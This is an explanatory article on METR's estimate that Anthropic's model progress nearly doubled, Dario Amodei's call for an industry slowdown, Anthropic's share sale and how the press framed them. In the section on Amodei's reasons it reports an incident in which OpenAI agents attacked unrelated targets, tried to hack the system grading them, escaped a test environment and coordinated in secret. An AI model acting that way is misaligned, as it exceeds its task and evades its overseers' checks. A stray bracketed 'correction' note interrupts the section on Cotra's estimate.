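# METR's finding that Anthropic's AI progress nearly doubled, set against Dario Amodei's call to slow down and Anthropic's share sale

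## What happened between September and December 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and dangers of advanced AI, reported that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup. Less than eight weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the whole industry to slow down. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. The Associated Press reported these facts together on the day of METR's report, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), and other outlets followed.

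### The company and the evaluator

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that makes Claude, a family of AI models that people use as a chatbot and, increasingly, to write and run software. It is a public benefit corporation, which means it can earn profits for its owners but its charter also commits it to a public purpose. Anthropic (2026) describes that purpose as securing the benefits of AI and mitigating its risks. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first six months of 2026, up from $1.16 billion in the same months of 2025.

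Anthropic competes with OpenAI, Google and a few others to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Training one takes an enormous amount of calculation, called training compute. More training compute has usually produced better models, so a company can make progress by buying more chips as well as by having better ideas. Developers check whether a new model is better using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, in programming or mathematics for instance, scored the same way for every model. Benchmarks work best for well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled is about tasks of that kind, and much real work is messier.

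METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is based in Berkeley, California. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments. On its website, METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners and says they have given it access and tokens (the units of text in which AI companies measure the use of their models). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a small news site, the Anthropic project took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and examined the company's own figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and how much its employees used AI.

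METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the change was due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is about Anthropic's own account, in the August 2026 edition of its periodic report on the dangers of its models. METR took no money from Anthropic for either, but it could do the work only because Anthropic invited it in, and Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information from the published text. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration, so outside readers can check only part of METR's reasoning.

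### How AI can speed up its own improvement

AI R&D is the research and engineering that goes into building and improving AI models. Much of it is writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and AI models can now do some of each. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. If a model helps researchers find improvements sooner, the next model arrives earlier or is better. That model then gives researchers more help, so the one after it comes sooner still. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay in which he called for a slowdown, Amodei (2026) wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry, including at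 Anthropic.

The effect is usually expressed as an acceleration factor, which is the current rate of improvement divided by an earlier rate. A factor of 2 means two years of past progress in one year. Reaching it takes far more than a doubling of researchers' output, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the Anthropic project and did not see the unredacted report.) She argues that a model's overall capability depends on training compute multiplied by the stock of "compute multipliers", the better algorithms and designs that get more out of the same chips.

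Because the two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If each normally supplies half of the growth and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers must grow three times as fast for total growth to double. If the multipliers normally supply two thirds of the growth, they must grow two and a half times as fast. Cotra also gets a range of about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

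Discoveries depend on computing power for testing ideas as well as on researchers' labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model. In its simplest form, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each. If the computing power for experiments stays on its old path, labour must therefore grow by the square of the speed-up in discoveries, or between 4 and 9 times. Researchers who go faster also use up the easy discoveries faster, so AI has to give them more and more help just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that the help now amounts to roughly a tenfold increase in labour.

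Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own gain at about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. It would not be appropriate to rely on that agreement.

 

[Correction: the sentence just before this is garbled and should be deleted; the text continues from "surprisingly close".]

The agreement is weak support, though, because the staff's figure rests on their own impressions and hers depends on giving computing power and labour equal weight. If discoveries depend more on computing power, the required increase is larger. She calls her estimate very uncertain. On this reasoning, a speed-up of this kind can fade, and it compounds only if each new model adds help faster than the remaining discoveries get harder.

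### Chronology

All dates are in 2026.

- 12 August: METR's staff begin work at Anthropic.
- 12 September: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* (the September essay).
- 26 October: Anthropic files its S-1, the document that US law requires before a public share sale.
- 29 October: METR's work at Anthropic ends.
- 2 November: Anthropic files a first amendment to the S-1 (the amended S-1).
- 5 November: METR publishes its two reports.
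- 9 November: Xataka, a Spanish technology site, publishes its article on the finding, the call and the share sale.
- 18 November: Anthropic sets the price of its shares.
- 19 November: The shares begin trading.
- 30 November: Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (the November essay), which announces steps by Anthropic itself.

Amodei made his call a month into METR's work at Anthropic, and in the essay he named METR as an example of the outside evaluators that AI companies should let in. He also wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, so he had already acknowledged the acceleration before METR reported on it. METR's reports added an outside estimate of its size at Anthropic and of how much AI contributed to it.

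### The share sale

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. In the United States, the company first files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets. The S-1 describes the company's business, finances and risks, and the company cannot sell the shares until the statement takes effect. Investors can sue over material misstatements in the S-1, so it has more legal weight than an essay by a chief executive.

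Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gave no price, and neither did the amended S-1. On 11 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026) reported that the price range and number of shares were still blank and that there was no trading date, although Chan and Huamani had written of a listing later that month.

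Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each on 18 November, and the SEC declared the registration statement effective the same day (Anthropic, 2026). The price was above the planned range of $70 to $78 reported in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). It valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), up from $965 billion in a private funding round in May.

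Anthropic sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares in the offering, for about $79.4 billion before costs, and existing shareholders sold the rest. The total of $81.3 billion made it the largest IPO in history, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic also gave the banks running the sale 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares.

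Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT. They opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, and closed at $97.17 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). The shares finished above their IPO price even though US share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

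By 6 December 2026, Anthropic was a listed company and had completed the share sale that coverage in early November had treated as a prospect. Investors who bought at the offer price had had thirteen days to read METR's public findings. It is hard to infer from the price how they judged those findings, because faster progress might mean better products sooner or might bring stricter regulation, and the price also reflects everything else that buyers believed about the company.

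### The point in dispute

The order of events does not settle whether Anthropic acted inconsistently. Amodei asked the leading developers to slow down together, with help from governments, and the step he committed Anthropic to take on its own was to let in outside evaluators. On that reading, the acceleration METR found is an example of the problem he described, and Anthropic broke no promise. A critic could reply that if Amodei believes the danger is real, he could at least slow his own company, which is helping to produce it, and that a record share sale gave him a strong reason not to.

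## Amodei's position: the leading developers should slow down together

In the September essay, Amodei asked AI developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He did not ask them to stop training models or give up technical work. He used "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align their models (get them to act reliably as their developers intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm this. He expected progress to still seem fast.

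Amodei's proposal is to slow the rate of progress, so it has no natural end date. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend that time on alignment. He believes a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when people were already calling for one, because models then could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so safety researchers could have learned little from them. By contrast, he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

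Two things had convinced him. The first was recursive self-improvement, which he thought "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" if left unchecked. He wrote that developers should pursue it very carefully, if at all. The second was an incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A large group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer) attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. *Date prisa lentamente* (Arjona, 2026), an article in a Spanish newsletter, adds that the agents had escaped from a test environment and coordinated in secret.

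The incident did little economic damage and hurt nobody. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. One incident cannot prove that forecast. He did not treat the incident as OpenAI's failure alone, and he acknowledged that similar, less severe ones had happened at Anthropic.

### The three steps

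Amodei's plan has three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order. The first is embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing access to a company similar to that of an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.

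In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as possible. Amodei was more pessimistic in an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued there that authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies slowed down, and said he did not see how anyone could persuade them to stop.

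Antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step. US law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back what they offer, and a pact among leading AI companies to delay better models could look like one. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues that real and perceived uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages AI companies from working together on safety. Its author wants policymakers to protect such cooperation more clearly, and thinks the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause.

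Others thought the requested relief would be a bad deal for the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's appeal for an antitrust exemption a ruse. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause. In an interview summarised by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价* (roughly, "AI giants' call to slow down is bargaining with the US government"), Sacks described the two companies as a duopoly, ahead of the rest in market share, revenue growth and model capability.

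Sacks is right that antitrust law restricts agreements between companies but does not stop a company from deciding by itself to train or release models more slowly. The legal obstacle is therefore a reason for governments to help with the second step, but it does not excuse Anthropic from slowing down alone.

### The condition Anthropic set in June

In June, Anthropic had already said when it would join a slowdown. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, mostly describes how far AI had taken over the work of building AI. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to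 be somewhat lower.

The company also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Claude was weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. These are Anthropic's figures about its own models, though not all are favorable.

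The authors wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. For that, developers would need systems to verify that others around the world had really slowed and that nobody was secretly using the slowdown to jump ahead. With such systems in place, Anthropic expected to slow down or stop too, provided that the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic stated this as an expectation, which is weaker than a promise.

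Anthropic acknowledged how hard this would be. Several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and the computers they use have many other purposes. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who decides. Verification regimes for other technologies took decades to build, and Anthropic thought there was less time for this one.

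Support for the idea spread during the summer. By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The petition, quoted in Fortune (2026), said the world lacks the tools "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Anthropic had wanted the option of a slowdown in June, but in September Amodei said that developers must slow down, and he offered to open Anthropic to checking before anyone else had agreed to anything.

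### The argument and its premises

Put together, the June paper and the September essay contain an argument of this form:

1. AI capabilities are improving faster than the work needed to make them safe.
2. A company that slows down alone loses its place to less careful rivals.
3. So the leading developers must slow down together, and each must be able to check that the others have done so.

The first premise compares how fast capabilities are advancing with how fast checking is, and most of the evidence is about capabilities. METR's later finding supports the claim that they are speeding up, at least at Anthropic and on well-specified tasks. Anthropic also reported that human review of code had become a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it, which suggests that some forms of checking lag behind.

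But AI can speed up safety research too. In April, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a team closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Safety work with a clear score may well keep up, but it is less clear whether the rest will. The first premise is plausible, but neither METR's finding nor Anthropic's paper measures the difference in speed between AI development and safety research.

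The second premise holds only if rivals are also moving quickly. Amodei thought self-improvement was starting across the industry, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar point on 6 September. He wrote that models could already carry out research projects and would soon be able to improve themselves without human help, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

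Those statements suggest that OpenAI is speeding up too, but they are not measurements. They do not provide an acceleration factor to compare with METR's for Anthropic, or show how soon OpenAI would overtake Anthropic if Anthropic slowed down.

### Why each company keeps going

Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table shows an example with two companies. The numbers are invented, and a higher number is better for that company.

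| Company A | Company B | Payoffs without verification (A, B) | Payoffs with verification (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| slows | slows | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| keeps going | slows | 4, 1 | 2.2, 1.9 |
| slows | keeps going | 1, 4 | 1.9, 2.2 |
| keeps going | keeps going | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the column without verification, A does better to continue whatever B does. If B slows, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by slowing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by slowing. The same holds for B, so both continue and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

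Verification matters because it lets each company make its own slowdown conditional on the other's. Knowing what B is doing would not help by itself, since A prefers to keep going in either case. Suppose both agree to slow down, and evaluators catch a cheat 90% of the time, early enough for the honest company to resume at full speed, so that both get 2. A company that cheats can then expect 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2, which is less than the 3 it would get by slowing down as agreed. If the chance of detection is *p*, a cheat can expect 4 − 2*p*, which is less than 3 when *p* is above one half.

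A company that slows down while its rival cheats can expect 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, slightly less than the 2 it would get by never slowing down. So a company that is sure its rival will cheat should not slow down, even with good evaluators. Verification makes an agreement stable once both sides expect it to hold, and it reduces the loss from misplaced trust, here from 1 to 0.1.

All of this depends on evaluators who can catch a cheat in time, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that Amodei's could. Supervisors work inside banks because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, Karpf expects the companies to capture their monitors, as Enron did its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the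 companies. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who considers METR too small and too dependent on Anthropic's permission to be a real check. METR's refusal of payment for its assessments answers part of this objection, but the pay gap remains and Anthropic can still end the access. Amodei's own call for governments to make evaluators compulsory would partly answer Karpf, if governments acted on it.

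An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would also leave out every other developer. Evaluators inside the two companies cannot monitor a developer in China, and the agreement might hand that developer the lead. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, places the hard questions here. It is more hopeful about regulation within a country than between countries, though still fairly pessimistic about both, and notes that governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before when the political will was there.

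### How rivals answered

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, replied "Dario is right" within an hour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed an hour and a half later, according to the times on the posts that Arjona reproduces. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and wrote that it had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes his one concrete commitment, "we will do the same", which referred to independent evaluators with employee-like access.

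In his post six days earlier, OpenAI's Pachocki had written that the moment "calls for extreme caution" and that he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily, as Insurance Journal reported. In June, OpenAI had emphasized the role of governments more. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted the company as saying that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group".

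The head of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei the same day, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had disagreed two days earlier. Parekh summarized the positions of Washington and Beijing as "pass". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* appeared under a remark by President Trump that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns.

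Rivals at least said they were willing to be checked, which is more than a pessimist would have predicted from the table. But neither Musk nor Altman named a rate of progress he would accept, and in the prisoner's dilemma a company that intends to keep going has good reason to welcome a slowdown in public. Altman's promise on evaluators is worth more than the agreement in principle, because outsiders can see whether he keeps it.

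### Could a leader slow down alone?

The payoffs in the table may not fit Anthropic. Karpf wrote in September that the company was winning the race and had been profitable for the past two quarters. A company with a lead can give up some of it and still be ahead. If slowing alone were worth 2.5 to Anthropic instead of 1, it would do better to slow even if it expected its rival to keep going.

In June the US government forced Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, as Parekh recounts, and three months later Karpf still judged the company to be ahead. This suggests that a short pause isn't always ruinous, but the evidence is weak because the order stopped sales, not research, and officials soon restricted OpenAI's new model as well.

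The condition "only if others do" can also excuse anything. If every company adopts it, each gives the others a reason to continue, and all of them can sound responsible while none slows down. It seems fair to ask whether a company that relies on the condition is working to make it come true, and whether it has specified in advance what would count as meeting it. Anthropic does fairly well on the first, since it committed to evaluators without waiting for anyone, and OpenAI promised to follow. It does worse on the second, because the June paper lists what a credible pause must specify but does not fill in those terms for Anthropic's own pledge.

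Amodei has a good reply to those who want Anthropic to stop altogether. Anthropic said in June that a pause by one company would change who the front-runner is without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. If the main danger comes from the most capable system anywhere, the world would gain almost nothing from such a pause, because a rival would build that system at about the same time. Anthropic's safety researchers would also no longer have the newest models to study, and Amodei would have less influence over other companies and governments.

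That reply is less convincing against a modest slowdown. A delay of a few weeks would not necessarily end Anthropic's lead, and it would give the company more time to find faults in its own models, whatever OpenAI did. Amodei seems to have accepted at least part of this argument, because in November he announced voluntary steps by Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

Only the second premise, that a company slowing alone loses its place to less careful rivals, therefore remains unproved. It is probably true of a long pause, but for a short one it depends on how large Anthropic's lead is and how quickly its rivals are closing it. "Less careful" is also Anthropic's judgment of its own competitors. The incident at OpenAI lends that judgment some support, but Amodei himself warned against reading the incident as one company's failure.

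## How the press set the finding beside the call and the share sale

Several other outlets ran the Associated Press (AP) story on METR's finding, often under a different headline. AP's own headline was "Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says". Readers could not tell from it who was calling for a slowdown, and might have assumed it was Anthropic's opponents. Chan and Huamani explained in their first sentence that the calls came from the company's own chief executive.

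That sentence ends with "according to an analysis released Thursday by an independent monitoring group", which makes METR look like the source of all of it, including the part about Amodei. But the reporters later say that METR asked whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster and how much of the change was due to AI. Neither question is about Amodei's call to slow down, so the comparison seems to be AP's own.

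Chan and Huamani mentioned the share sale twice. They wrote that Anthropic had invited METR to examine its data "as it prepares for its Wall Street debut", and later that it planned to go public that month, in what could be the largest IPO ever. The phrase about the debut is loose, since METR's staff began work more than ten weeks before Anthropic filed its S-1. Companies prepare for a listing long before they file, so METR's work probably did overlap with the preparations. But a reader could take the invitation for part of the sales effort, and the story contains no evidence of that.

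The reporters gave a different reason why the findings mattered. Most of what the public knows about AI and its risks comes from the companies that make it, and the Trump administration has encouraged those companies to police themselves. An outsider's access to internal data was therefore news regardless of what Amodei had written. The reporters also noted that he published his essay during METR's assessment, and near the end they reported that he had championed embedded evaluators and named METR as a suitable one. Readers who got that far would know that he had described the speed-up himself and asked for outsiders to check it.

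### From "amid" to "despite"

Other outlets changed the headline. KSL in Utah ran the story as *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and ABC News used the shorter *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Both headlines dropped the word "outside", which had shown readers that the finding did not come from Anthropic.

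The summaries that accompanied the two reprints used the same sentence, which put the company's pace at twice last year's "despite CEO Dario Amodei's calls to slow down model capabilities". Because the wording is identical, AP may well have supplied it with the story. The sentence goes further by dropping AP's "around" before "twice" and using "despite" where the headline and the opening sentence have "amid".

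KSL also printed a list of key points in which the "group" itself appears to draw the contrast. There, it "said" that Anthropic was accelerating AI development twice as fast as last year, despite the call. This wording also confuses speed with acceleration. METR found that speed had roughly doubled, and a car that goes from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour has doubled its speed but not necessarily its acceleration.

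Other editors softened the story. Scripps television stations in San Diego and Tallahassee ran the Associated Press story as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). "Reportedly" makes the finding sound like a rumour, although a named organisation had published it that day. The Scripps summary repeated AP's first sentence but left out the reference to Amodei, so someone who read only the headline and summary would not have learned who made the "slowdown calls".

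In India, the Deccan Chronicle printed Chan and Huamani's story on 6 November and ended the headline with ": Report". It used their sentence about how much the public depends on AI companies for information as the subheading. The same article was thus presented as a story about a company acting against its chief executive's advice or about the shortage of independent evidence, depending on which sentence an editor moved to the top.

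### The contrast in Spanish-language coverage

The press had linked Amodei's call to slow down with Anthropic's share sale before METR published its finding. On 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay, the Argentine newspaper La Nación asked in the headline of *¿Debe Anthropic hacer una pausa en una posible salida a bolsa?* (2026) whether Anthropic should pause a possible listing worth $2 trillion. The article's summary described a company that wanted to slow AI development "in the midst of a panic attack" about safety. Amodei had not proposed pausing the share sale. Writers could later add METR's finding to this comparison.

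On 9 November, the Spanish technology site Xataka ran a headline saying, in translation, that Anthropic had asked for AI development to slow down, "but its AI is advancing twice as fast as last year". Alcolea (2026), in *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, opened by calling Amodei's essay a curious message. He recalled Xataka's earlier suggestion that the call had less to do with responsibility than with finances that might soon stop adding up. He then wrote, "Time puts everything in its place", and turned directly to METR's estimate.

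METR had not confirmed the suspicion, though the order of those sentences suggests it had. A measurement of how fast models improve on benchmarks doesn't show whether a company's costs are straining it or why its chief executive wrote an essay. The suspicion about motive may be right, but it needs financial evidence.

Alcolea was more careful after the opening than in his headline. He gave METR's comparison period (March 2024 to October 2025), named the index behind the estimate of 1.9, and included a range from 1.3 to 3. He reported METR's view that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and described this as a subjective estimate. He also wrote that Anthropic had not hidden its use of AI to build AI, which fits poorly with the suggestion that METR had exposed the company.

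Xataka tilted the article toward the higher figure by setting apart a quotation in which METR said it would not be surprised by a rate closer to three times the historical one. METR would have been just as unsurprised by a rate of 1.3 times. Alcolea gave both figures in his text, but the quotation includes only the higher one.

*Anthropic pide frenar la IA justo cuando sus modelos IA avanzan* (2026) appeared the same day in Qué!, another Spanish outlet. In the full headline, Anthropic asks for a slowdown "just when" its models are advancing at double the pace. "Just when" may suggest hypocrisy, but people also tend to ask for a slowdown when things are speeding up. The present tense "asks" makes an eight-week-old essay sound new.

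Qué! wrote in its summary that the company had "censored" the most revealing evidence. Under their arrangement, Anthropic could redact material and METR could say that material had been redacted, which it did. "Censored" suggests that Anthropic had suppressed a finding, but METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Still, Qué! mentioned the redactions in its summary, where even a hurried reader would see them, while AP did not mention them in its headline or opening.

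### Reports without the contrast

Other outlets published the finding without mentioning the call. The most prominent was Reuters' *Anthropic’s models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026), published the same day as AP's story. Reuters treated the assessment as some of the clearest evidence yet that AI was speeding up its own development. It gave both the 1.9 and 80% estimates, and warned that the second was uncertain. It also reported METR's judgment that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

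Reuters mentioned recent warnings from AI researchers that self-improving systems might become hard to control. It did not mention that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had issued one of them eight weeks earlier. It reported that METR had drawn on confidential research, but not that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence from the published version. It also left out the share sale and METR's range.

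On 6 November, EconoTimes published *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The article is short and almost entirely about the estimate. It gives three ranges: a statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a spread of 1.1 to 2.9 from different methods of analysis, and the broader judgment that 1.3 or 3 would be unsurprising. It also mentions the redactions. EconoTimes was following the share sale closely in other articles and evidently regarded it as a separate subject.

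The same day, Lorica (2026) reported the finding in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, published in Gradient Flow, a newsletter and website about AI. Unlike AP, Reuters and EconoTimes, he noted that the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. He still thought the central finding was significant and that it raised questions about regulation, such as what counts as AI-driven self-improvement and what a meaningful independent evaluation would require.

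The table compares these reports. "No" applies to the whole article.

| Outlet | Date in November | Amodei's call | Share sale | Redactions | METR's uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP, Chan and Huamani | 5 | Headline and text | Text | Text | No |
| Reuters | 5 | No | No | No | No |
| EconoTimes | 6 | No | No | Text | 1.5 to 2.8, 1.1 to 2.9, 1.3 to 3 |
| Gradient Flow, Lorica | 6 | No | No | Text | 1.1 to 2.9 |
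| Xataka, Alcolea | 9 | Headline and text | Not in headline or opening | Not in headline or opening | 1.3 to 3 |
| Qué! | 9 | Headline | Not in headline or summary | Summary | Not in headline or summary |

AP was the only one of the six to put the share sale next to the finding in plain terms, but it did not cite the amended S-1 that Anthropic had filed three days earlier. Neither did Reuters, EconoTimes or Lorica. This seems a missed opportunity. The listing date shows that Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, which nobody disputes. The company's statements to prospective investors about slowing down would have been much better evidence of whether it meant what Amodei wrote.

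Some commentators knew what Amodei had written and drew the opposite lesson from Xataka's. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post on METR's report, Mowshowitz (2026) found the results consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been telling everyone. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) He wrote that people with inside information had been "shouting from the rooftops" that the situation was grim, and he was puzzled that so many were surprised when an outsider looked at the same information and agreed. He did not excuse the companies, which he said could choose to stop.

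Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, thought the press should have focused on how little of the evidence people outside the company get to see, and how late they see it, rather than on the speed-up, which Amodei had already named as his first concern in September. If a model helps build its successor, a delay in disclosing progress outside the company leaves less time for somebody to intervene.

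### What "amid" can support

AP's headline is accurate if "amid" means that two things happened at the same time, but the overlap was short. METR dates the faster pace from October 2025, and its work ended only about seven weeks after Amodei's essay, so the call coincided with the last part of a year of faster progress. The estimate of 1.9 covers the whole period since October 2025, so it cannot show whether Anthropic's pace changed after the essay.

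This is a particular problem for Xataka's headline, "Anthropic asked for a slowdown, but its AI is advancing twice as fast", which reads as if Anthropic made the request and then failed to honour it. Most of the advance came before the request. Alcolea partly corrected this himself by noting that METR had started work before Amodei's essay appeared.

Few people read "amid" so literally, because putting two facts in one headline implies that they are connected. At least two connections are possible here. The speed-up might show that Amodei's call was empty, or it might be the reason he made it. METR's finding is compatible with both, and so is "amid". "Despite" is less neutral because it implies that the call should have prevented Anthropic's progress. To justify "despite", an outlet would need to show that Amodei had promised a slowdown by Anthropic alone, or that the company had a realistic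 chance to slow down in those seven weeks and declined. AP shows neither in its text, which describes a call to the AI industry and leaves out the conditions Anthropic had attached to its own participation.

AP still seems right to have reported both the finding and the call. When a chief executive writes that his industry must slow down, an obvious question is how fast his own company is going, and METR had just provided the best available answer. Reuters avoided the insinuation by omitting the call, but its readers would have wanted to know about it. AP's body text handles both fairly. The problems are the attribution to METR and the summaries with "despite", which many people will have read without the rest.

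The missing range also affects the contrast with Amodei's call and the share sale. If the true factor is 1.3, Anthropic is improving its models 30% faster than before, and the contrast is much weaker than a "twice as fast" headline suggests. If it is 3, the contrast is stronger than any of these outlets reported. AP told readers that METR's team had some internal disagreement and uncertainty, but it gave no numbers, so readers could not judge how much this mattered.

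AP called METR's report "peppered" with caveats and passed on many of them. Chan and Huamani explained that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, that the redactions limited what METR could communicate, and that METR's view of AI's contribution was partly a guess. None of these caveats appeared in the headlines, which described progress on well-specified tasks as "AI development" in general.

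Two of the caveats changed as the press reported them. AP wrote that Anthropic might have "understated its previous progress", making the latest figure look bigger. EconoTimes and Brinsa instead say that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been relatively slow, which would make the later increase look larger. AP's wording suggests that the company reported its progress inaccurately, while the other version concerns only how fast it was progressing. AP probably misstated the caveat, since the other two accounts agree.

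AP also wrote that the researchers had found no bottlenecks holding back Anthropic's progress. Reuters reported only that they had seen no convincing sign of a major bottleneck in the coming year. Reuters' claim is weaker, because failing to find a bottleneck doesn't establish that none exists, and the difference affects how alarmed a reader should be. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check either version.

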